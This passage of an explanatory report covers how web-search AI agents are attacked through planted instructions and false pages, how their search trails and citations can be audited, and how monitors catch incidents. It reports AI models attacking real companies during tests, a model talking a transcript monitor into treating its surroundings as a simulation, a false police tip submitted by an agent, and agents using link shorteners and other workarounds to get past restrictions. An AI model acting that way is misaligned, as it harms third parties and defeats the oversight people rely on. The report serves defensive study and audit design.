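Resisting planted instructions is also a different skill from doubting false claims. When GPT-5 chose its own searches in Dong and colleagues' test, it never followed a planted instruction but repeated the misinformation in 8.3% of runs. With one fixed search, it followed the instruction in 5.0% of runs and repeated the misinformation in 35.6%. A prompt warning about unreliable websites did little to help the models tested with it. GPT-4.1-mini recognised 44% of the fake pages when asked only to look for them, yet it often relied on such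 pages when answering questions.

### Limiting what the page can influence

Another approach is to keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions. In the weaker version of this approach, the harness marks outside text as data, or the developer trains the model to follow instructions from only one channel. Luo and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defences against planted instructions. Marking text as data also doesn't protect against a page that contains only false claims.

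The stronger form fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the plan is to find a shipping rate and enter it in a spreadsheet, a hostile page can supply the wrong rate but can't add a step that sends an email. A research agent can't work entirely this way, because it has to choose its next query based on what it has just read. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed plans can protect actions like sending a report but not the direction of the research.

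A compromise is to keep follow-up queries close to the user's original question. In a test on 10 queries, this cut the share of infected research from 38.5% to 18.3%. The restriction failed against agenda seeding, presumably because asking how products score on a new measure looks like a natural follow-up.

To limit false answers, the harness can have the model answer from each search result separately and then combine the answers. This provably limits the damage when only a few pages are bad. But the guarantee covers only a single round of search, and attackers who coordinate pages aim to break the assumption that most of the evidence is genuine.

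Restricted permissions work even when the model doesn't recognize a malicious instruction. An agent without a payment tool can't pay, whatever instructions a page contains. This makes restricted permissions the strongest protection against harmful actions, but designers have to find every route by which data could leave, including image links and requests split into fragments. An operator can have one agent search the open web without access to private data, and another handle the private data without being able to open web pages. The second agent should treat the first one's report as untrusted, since it could contain an instruction planted in a web page.

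Human approval suits actions that are rare and easy to understand, such as a payment. It works much less well for opening pages, because a research agent may open dozens per task, and a long address containing an account number looks like many harmless ones. The agent may also describe the action to the user in the attacker's words. Fourteen studies in Luo and colleagues' survey tested defences, including prompts, detection, source credibility, structural limits and training, but none tested human approval. Until someone tests human approval against adaptive attackers, operators would do better to block addresses the agent has composed than to ask a person about each one.

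## What a search trail shows and what it leaves out

An operator who suspects that a page misled an agent can look for that page in the search trail, the record of the agent's queries, results, page reads and citations. A user can check the same record to see whether a claim has a source. How much either learns depends on which parts of the trail were kept.

### What a complete trail would hold

| Item | What a reviewer can establish with it |
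|---|---|
| Each query | What the agent was looking for, and whether it sent private information to the search company |
| The time of each search and page read | Which version of a page the agent could have seen |
| The ranked results | Which sources the agent could have used but passed over |
| The pages it opened | Where it looked beyond the extracts in the results |
| The exact text the model received | What the model had to work with, including any hidden text |
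| A link from each claim to its source | Where to check the claim |

The exact text the model read is the hardest item to replace. Without it, a reviewer has to fetch the page again, and the page may have changed. If the model filters the search results before reading them, as Anthropic's newer tool allows, a copy of the unfiltered results would include passages that the model never read.

Developers who use a model company's own search tool get only part of this. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, the response lists each search, usually with its queries, and each page that a reasoning model opened. Each citation includes the page's URL and title and the citation's position in the answer. Developers can also request the URLs of all the pages the model consulted, which often outnumber the citations. OpenAI provides the model's reasoning only in encrypted form.

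Anthropic returns each result's address, title and last update, but encrypts the page's content. The developer sends the encrypted text back in later turns so that citations keep working, and so may store a copy of the evidence without being able to read it. Google Cloud's *web search* guide describes the same encryption for customers who use Claude there. A 2025 version of Anthropic's guide gives a limit of 150 characters for the passage quoted in a citation. With xAI, a developer who turns off inline citations may still get a list of sources, but nothing that connects them to particular claims.

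Users often see less than developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic require developers to display clickable citations, but a user sees the queries and the uncited pages only if the developer chooses to show them.

An operator who buys search from an independent company such as Exa or Ceramic can keep a much better record, because the results pass through the operator's harness before they reach the model. The twenty-search example produced 100,000 tokens of results, or roughly 400 kilobytes. A million such tasks would produce about 400 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Cheap independent search can therefore make an agent easier to audit if the operator saves the results.

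A vendor's log may also be incomplete. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied 13,929 answers that 11 search models gave to real users in March and April 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models, the pages in the log matched the cited pages almost perfectly, yet 7% of the citations pointed to pages that weren't in the log. The researchers suspect that OpenAI removed pages from the log that the model had read but not cited. The model may also have recalled some addresses from training. OpenAI now offers the full list of pages. Strauss and colleagues want every vendor to provide a standard record of each search step, with a stable identifier for each page. Existing monitoring software could store these records.

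### Following one claim to its source

Suppose an agent's report on a town's services claims that bin collection is free and cites the council's page. A reviewer opens the page and finds a charge of £52. There are at least three possible explanations:

| What happened | What the saved text would contain | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the page or cited the wrong one | Only the £52 charge | Correct the claim and check others from the same run |
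| The council introduced the charge after the agent's visit | A statement that collection is free | Update the claim |
| Hidden text told AI assistants to call the service free | The £52 charge and the hidden instruction | Block the page and look for it in other runs |

The live page looks the same in all three cases, so a reviewer without the saved text would probably blame the model each time. A web archive such as the Wayback Machine may have a copy of the page from around the right date. That copy could show that a charge is new, but a browser wouldn't display the hidden text in it, just as it doesn't display most planted instructions. The reviewer would have to read the copy's code to find the text, and even that would fail if the site had shown the instruction only to AI agents.

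Without a citation, the reviewer doesn't know which page to open. If the text the model read was saved, they could search it for the word "bin". If only the addresses were saved, they might have to fetch 200 pages, some of which would have changed. If neither was saved, they couldn't tell whether the claim came from a page or from the model's training.

A claim can also pass the check and still be false. If someone publishes a fake council page that describes the service as free, the page supports the claim. Checking a citation shows only that the claim agrees with its source, so a reviewer needs other evidence that the source is right.

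Tracing a claim is harder when several agents share the work. In many deep research systems, some agents search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic method for tracing a sentence back through these steps. The method finds the passages an agent used for the sentence, then checks whether they support it and whether the agent kept their citations. If both hold, it repeats the check on the agent that wrote those passages, until it finds an error or reaches an original page. It uses the text saved in the system's log, so it still works when pages have changed or gone behind a paywall.

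In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of all the errors were claims that the agent's material didn't support. Most of the others were missing or incomplete citations, and a claim with a missing citation may well be true. On 50 sentences that people also checked, the method used to classify errors chose the same type of error, or agreed that there was none, only 76% of the time.

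### How often the cited page supports the claim

A reader can't check a citation if the page doesn't load. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links from ten models and agents, and 168,000 from three others. Among the ten, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest share and also gave the most links per question, 113.

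The researchers then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they counted links without one as invented. These made up 3.0% to 13.3% of all links. The researchers call these rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high because the archive has never stored some real pages. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had archived copies, so those pages had probably disappeared since they were indexed.

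Far more citations fail because the page doesn't support the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) fetched the cited pages and had a language model compare them with the claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) did a similar comparison for citations to biomedical research.

| Audit | Sample | Share with support |
|---|---|---|
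| Venkit and colleagues | 303 questions, nine search assistants and research agents | 31% to 79% of citations |
| Onweller and colleagues | 130 questions, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 39% to 77% of cited claims |
| Onweller and colleagues | The same questions, three open models | 24% to 51% of cited claims |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations from three models | 37% fully, 47% partly |
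| Hirsch and colleagues | 20 questions, three open research systems | 59%, 29% and 7% of claims that needed a citation |

The last row is stricter than the others because a claim without a citation counts as a failure. This matters for products like Copilot's Think Deeper mode, which gave about one citation for every three statements in Venkit and colleagues' audit. The low scores in that row have different causes. The system that scored 29% sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. The system that scored 7% often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

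Some individual figures are doubtful. Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. Their best system, GPT-5's deep research mode, scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which would be an unlikely coincidence for averages over hundreds of questions. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, the model that rated relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about half of an average web page. If the fact check used the same extract, it would have missed any supporting text further down the page.

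Language models may also accept too many claims when checking them against sources. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with a model 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported them. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. The share of claims rated as fully supported was therefore about 22 percentage points higher for the model than for the researchers. Part of the gap came from one product whose claims confused the researchers, but the true support rates could still be lower than those published in the table.

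People checking answers without a model's help have found similar problems. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a project of public broadcasters, journalists rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. A third of the answers had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major factual errors. None of these audits tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

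### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make. The table shows the share of cited claims that the sources supported.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a quick look wouldn't reveal the decline. The researchers think the models had too much material to keep track of. Longer research may also produce claims that are more detailed or combine several pages, which a single citation is less likely to support in full.

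Venkit and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 79.1% of citations were accurate, compared with 31.4% in its ordinary search mode, though deep research mode's repeated 87.5% scores make the comparison less trustworthy. A product designed for long research may handle many sources better than a model given only a higher search limit. An operator who raises the limit because searches have become cheap should check a sample of citations before and after the change.

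### Whether the cited page produced the answer

Even an accurate citation doesn't prove that the model used the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with an answer that names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and then found a document that supported it. The citation is correct and the search trail looks the same in both cases.

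Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations change. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions using five passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. The researchers copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

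The citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model did about as badly. Their training had rewarded correct answers but not citing the passage they had used.

These rates don't measure how many citations misidentify the source of an answer. The model may have used the Ledger article both times and cited the wrong source the second time. The model could also have added a citation after writing the answer, even if that citation didn't change. The experiment does show that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites.

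A page's position also affects whether it is cited. *CITECHOICE* (2026) compared pairs of documents that supported the same claim. Among pairs a human reviewer confirmed, a better rank raised a document's chance of being cited by 9.6 percentage points. A better structure raised it by 5.9 points, though that estimate is less certain.

AI models don't always cite the pages they visit. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten sites and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no usable citation in 92% of all answers, and in about 88% of answers for which the log recorded a search. The logs can't show whether the uncited pages affected the answers.

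In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested which pages matter to a search agent. Their agent, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, searched Wikipedia to answer 1,000 questions that each required several facts. For each page the agent had read, they deleted it from the results and reran the search from that point. They then compared the two runs on the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of steps.

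In one example, an agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needed her name for its next query. An agent might reasonably cite only the later page that named the party, and a reviewer who followed that citation wouldn't see the earlier passage that led the agent there.

In 23,322 such tests, removing a page made the combined result worse about 37% of the time. Nearly all of those pages were useless to a model that read them alone with the question. But removing the typical page made no difference, and on average the answers were very slightly better after a removal. Some of the 37% is therefore probably due to chance, since any small change can alter an agent's later steps. Removing an irrelevant page or reordering the results would give a baseline for estimating how much.

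Removing one page at a time also misses cases where either of two pages is enough to produce the answer. If two pages describe bin collection as free, the agent may give the same answer when either one is missing, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that neither page influenced it. When several pages may have the same author, the reviewer should remove them together.

Altering a page can be more informative than removing it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) compares an agent's score under three conditions: with only the permitted information, with an added source that contains the right answer, and with a matching source that contains a wrong one. Suppose the scores are 50%, 70% and 45%. Making the right answer available raises the score by 20 points. The 25-point gap between the last two scores is due to the content of the added sources, since the agent had an extra source to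 read in both cases.

A reviewer could do the same with the bin claim by changing "free" to "£40" in the saved page and rerunning the agent. If the new report gives the price as £40, the page can change what the agent reports. If it still describes the service as free, the claim probably came from another page or the model's own knowledge. The reviewer would need several runs of each version, because an agent's reports vary from one run to the next.

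These tests are affordable for one important claim but not for a whole trail. The cached input for a twenty-search run with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $1.19 at the price given earlier, so ten reruns would cost about $12. Rerunning the whole task once for each of 200 pages would cost about $238.

### Why a partial trail still helps

An answer with citations, even imperfect ones, is easier to check than one given from memory. If a model says without a source that bin collection is free, the reviewer has to find the council's page to check. A citation usually saves that step, and a citation that doesn't support the claim is a useful warning. The audits could measure unsupported claims only because the agents had named their sources.

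Software can do some of this checking. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal questions, splits an answer into individual claims and compares each with its citation. Two annotators with legal training reviewed 148 of these claims without seeing the system's verdicts. The system flagged 87.5% of the claims the annotators considered problematic, and about 80% of its flags were justified. It can't flag a claim it missed while splitting the answer, so its real detection rate may be lower.

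Dead links are easier to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and looks for archived copies. The share of dead links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. Even when a link works, its content still needs checking. Hirsch and colleagues found that telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of more than three points, so the true gain could be smaller.

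A citation can be useful even if the model added it after writing the answer. A resident who asks whether bin collection is free needs a reliable page that confirms the answer, whether or not the model read it first. Knowing which page led an agent to act matters more to an operator investigating why the agent paid a false invoice, because blocking the wrong page would leave it open to the same attack.

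The strongest objection is Luo and colleagues' earlier point that citations can lead readers to trust a report more than they should. A reader who finds three links accurate and accepts the rest without checking them may be worse off than one who gets an answer with no sources and treats it as a guess.

An operator who can't keep everything should first save the exact text the model received, along with the address of each page and the time it was read. A reviewer can later search that text for support when a claim has no citation. If the operator keeps only the citations and the pages change, reviewers may be unable to recover what the model read.

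## Whether people can review the trail in time

Saving everything a model reads lets people review it later, but they may get to the important part too late. If an agent makes 20 searches for a task and each returns ten results, it leaves 200 results to check. An operator that runs 10,000 such tasks a day adds two million results, and people can read only a small part of them.

### The hours a sample takes

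In the earlier example, twenty searches produced 100,000 tokens of results, or 500 tokens per result. That is about 375 words. If a reviewer reads 240 words a minute, a 1% sample of one day's results takes

20,000 results × 375 words ÷ 240 words per minute = 31,250 minutes ≈ 520 hours

The operator would need 65 people reading for eight hours each. At 20 seconds per result, 14 people could review the sample, but they would notice little more than an odd web address. Reading a full web page of average length for each result would take about 2,600 hours for the sample.

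Reviewers would do better to read 100 whole tasks than 20,000 results scattered across many tasks. The reading time is the same, and they can see what the user asked and what the agent did with each page. Even then, the important part may be a small fraction of the record. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions, then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. This second attack took about 150 of the run's more than 2,000 actions.

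A sample of 100 tasks is large enough to measure common faults. If 40% of tasks contain an unsupported citation, the sample will usually put the rate between 30% and 50%. It is far too small to measure rare faults. By the highest of the earlier estimates for pages chosen at random, 130 tasks in a million end in a hijack, which is 1.3 a day for this operator. Reviewers who read 1% of tasks would come across one about every 77 days. In a field where attackers target one search in 100, the earlier example gives 33 hijacks a day. Reviewers would then come across one about every three days, and the other 99% of hijacks would go unread.

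### Fixed rules

Software can apply a fixed rule to every task and pass on only the matches. Anthropic did this when it looked for more incidents like the four it had analysed. It had first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (complete records of a model's runs) from tests where it thought Claude might have reached the internet. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems, which Anthropic found only in August.

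The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The first scan removed 98% of the transcripts, but at five minutes each, people would still have needed almost 400 working years to read the rest.

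That rule wouldn't help with a search agent, because all of its transcripts contain web addresses. An operator could instead flag submitted forms, payments, web addresses that contain text from private files, or runs with more than 100 searches. Such rules are easy to run and explain, but they flag only what someone thought to look for.

Rules that try to recognise hostile text produce many more false alarms. If the search filter described earlier were used as an alarm on two million results a day, it would flag about 12,000 harmless ones. Checking each day's false alarms would take 200 hours at a minute each.

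### Review by another model

A second model can read everything. The 10,000 tasks produce a billion tokens of results a day, and reading them once costs $8,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 or $100 with GPT-6 Luna. The $100 is about the cost of a few hours of a person's time, but a cheaper model will probably miss more. GPT-4.1-mini missed more than half of the fake pages in the earlier test. The reviewing model reads the same hostile pages as the agent, so it should have no tools that a planted instruction could lead it to misuse.

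Anthropic tested several of its monitors on three of the four incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most programmers use to install Python software. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the similar name. In the third, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped when it realised they were real. The table shows the share of each model's turns or actions that a monitor would have flagged.

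| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers, which block | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code's "auto mode" classifier, which blocks | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Caught only because the model described the harm |

The monitor in the last row missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. Hiding the reasoning would have made the third incident harder to detect, because only the model's own account of the harm revealed it. An operator could therefore run the check twice, with and without the reasoning. A search agent's notes could mislead a reviewer in the same way if they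 described a fake page as the official site.

These figures measure detection, but a monitor's usefulness also depends on its false alarms. Anthropic doesn't use the two blocking classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much, but that gives little idea of how often they would wrongly flag ordinary research. Suppose a monitor catches half of all hijacked tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In the heavily targeted field, it would flag about 16 hijacks and 100 harmless tasks a day. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 19 hours instead of the random sample's 520, and would find half the hijacks instead of one in 100. On randomly chosen pages, the same monitor would raise 100 false alarms a day and catch a hijack roughly every day and a half. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop looking closely.

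A small random sample of tasks is still useful alongside the monitor, because people can only learn what the monitor misses by reading tasks it didn't flag.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description, and then submitted the form.

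The model sent the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. The police learned of it nine days after that, when Anthropic told them on 7 October, though the tip had been in their records for more than eleven weeks. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police confirmed the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

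The submission was in the log from the first day. A rule that flagged every submitted form could have alerted someone that night, though it would also have flagged harmless forms, such as a site's search box.

This didn't require an attacker. Browsers read pages and send forms over the same connection, so an agent that can operate a web page to read it can often write to it too. Bot Mutiny reports that Haiku's instructions prohibited purchases, logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data and any destructive submission. They did not prohibit submitting forms, and a model may not treat a tip as destructive in the way that deleting a file is. A list of forbidden actions omits whatever its author didn't foresee. A harness that allowed only a short list of actions, such as opening pages and following links, would have blocked the tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

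The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some of them on websites run by US government agencies. The company sorted them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
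- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches pages

A shortened link hides its destination until someone opens it, so a rule that checks only the requested address can miss where it leads. All four kinds began with access that an agent might need for research. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around obstacles that keep it from completing a task. The false tip doesn't seem to fit this explanation because nothing had blocked the model, so better training against persistence might not have prevented it.

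Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It did so even though it had complete logs and some of the strongest models available to read them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a similar change and no longer allows internet access as standard. It had deliberately allowed access in a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

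Companies that sell search agents can't cut their agents off from the web, but many of these agents don't need to contact live websites. A search service that returns page text from its own index lets an agent read the police page but gives it no way to submit the form. This kind of cheap search can therefore be safer than a browser, as long as the operator doesn't also give the agent a browser.

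### Blocking in advance and reviewing afterwards

Some harm is easy to undo if a reviewer finds it soon enough. An operator can correct a wrong citation before the user relies on the report, or hold the report until someone has checked it. Even a daily review may come too late for harm that can't be undone, since the runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Some safeguards block an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is less strict. It denies the action but gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else. After three denials in a row, it asks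 the user.

Letting the agent continue saves work when the block was a mistake, but it also lets a persistent agent try again. When Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with auto mode's blocks in place, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, which the classifier also blocked.

More searching makes blocking more disruptive. Suppose a classifier checks every call and wrongly blocks one in 1,000. The chance that it interrupts a harmless task is

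1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2% with 20 calls, or 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% with 100 calls

For the operator with 10,000 tasks a day, that means about 200 interrupted tasks in the first case and 950 in the second. If each check took half a second, checking would also add ten seconds to a run of twenty searches that otherwise takes about eight. If the classifier checked only forms, payments and messages, and a typical task had two of these, it would interrupt about 20 harmless tasks a day.

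A blocking classifier also has to decide before the outcome is known. Auto mode would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because the run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. The later review caught that incident because by then the model had identified and described the harm. Operators therefore have reason to use a blocking classifier for the few actions that change something outside the harness, and later review for the many searches and page reads. Restricting the agent's permissions leaves the classifier fewer actions to judge.

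### Who holds the records

A reviewer also needs access to the trail. Cloudflare records search requests in the customer's gateway logs, while all three of its search providers support "zero data retention" for those requests, meaning they don't keep the data after answering. This protects users because fewer companies store their queries, but it can also leave the operator with the only copy. If the operator deletes its logs after a complaint, an investigator can't get the agent's searches from Ceramic or Exa.

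People harmed by an agent have even less information. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for weeks but didn't know that an AI model had written it. They depended on Anthropic to find the connection and tell them.

Paying for searches without an account makes it even harder to identify who is behind an agent. An ordinary search account links every query to a customer. Brave's payment option removes that link and leaves only a receipt on a public blockchain for each search. The receipt shows which digital wallet paid, when and how much, but not the query or the owner's name. Someone who wants to avoid being traced could use a new wallet for each task, and twenty searches would cost 10 cents.

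An honest operator can check its own logs against the receipts. If an agent's wallet shows 200 payments and the harness logged 180 searches, the agent made 20 searches that the harness missed. Giving each agent its own wallet would show which agent made them.

### What a trail reveals about the user

A search trail can reveal intimate details of a person's life. Someone may ask an agent about a lump, a divorce and a debt in one afternoon, and the agent turns each question into dozens of detailed queries. Luo and colleagues note that a deep research agent may retrieve material tens to hundreds of times in one session. They list search companies and anyone watching the network as possible attackers, because both can see what the agent searches for.

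An observer can learn a good deal about an agent's research without seeing its queries. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes an attack on agents whose traffic is encrypted. The observer can see which domains the agent visits, such as those of a hospital, a charity and an insurer, but can't read the pages.

1. The attacker runs a similar agent on many known prompts and records the domains it visits for each.
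2. From these pairs, the attacker builds a model that guesses a prompt from a list of domains.
3. The attacker applies the model to the domains that the victim's agent visits.

Patterns that recur over several sessions can reveal lasting traits of the user. More searching probably makes this easier, because a longer list of domains is more distinctive. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a related attack that uses patterns in encrypted traffic to identify which agents a person uses, then infers details about the person from that use over time.

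These attacks have limits. *SkillWatermark* (2026) notes that guessing a prompt from domains assumes the user has no VPN, which would hide the sites they visit from observers on the local network. Searching an index also reveals less to the observer, who sees a connection to the search company instead of connections to each website. However, the search company receives every query in full.

The same research shows why it is hard to make a log anonymous. If an operator deletes the queries and keeps only the domains, someone who obtains the log could run the same attack on it. The user would still be at some risk, and a reviewer could no longer see what the agent asked or read.

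Deleting logs sooner protects users better but can destroy evidence. Anthropic noticed the false tip after 72 days, so it would have missed it if it had deleted its logs after 30. The Opus 4.6 incident from January came to light in August, so a six-month limit would have been too short. An operator could keep full records for a long time when the agent submitted a form, made a payment or set off an alarm, and delete the rest sooner. For runs that only read pages, a few weeks may be enough for a model to check them all and for users to complain about errors. Those checks would miss attacks that nobody yet knows how to recognise, but storing every user's questions for a year puts many people at risk for the sake of a few investigations.

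### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and safety components of some regulated products. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

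These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Searching the web doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. An agent that researches and ranks job applicants would normally fall under the logging rules, however few searches it makes, while one that compares hotels normally would not. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't list what each log entry must contain, so an operator might comply without saving the exact text of the pages its agent read. Deployers must assign people to oversee a high-risk system and must monitor how it works, but the Act sets no deadline for reading the logs. An operator could meet the storage rule by keeping a false tip on file for the full six months, even if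 nobody looked at it.
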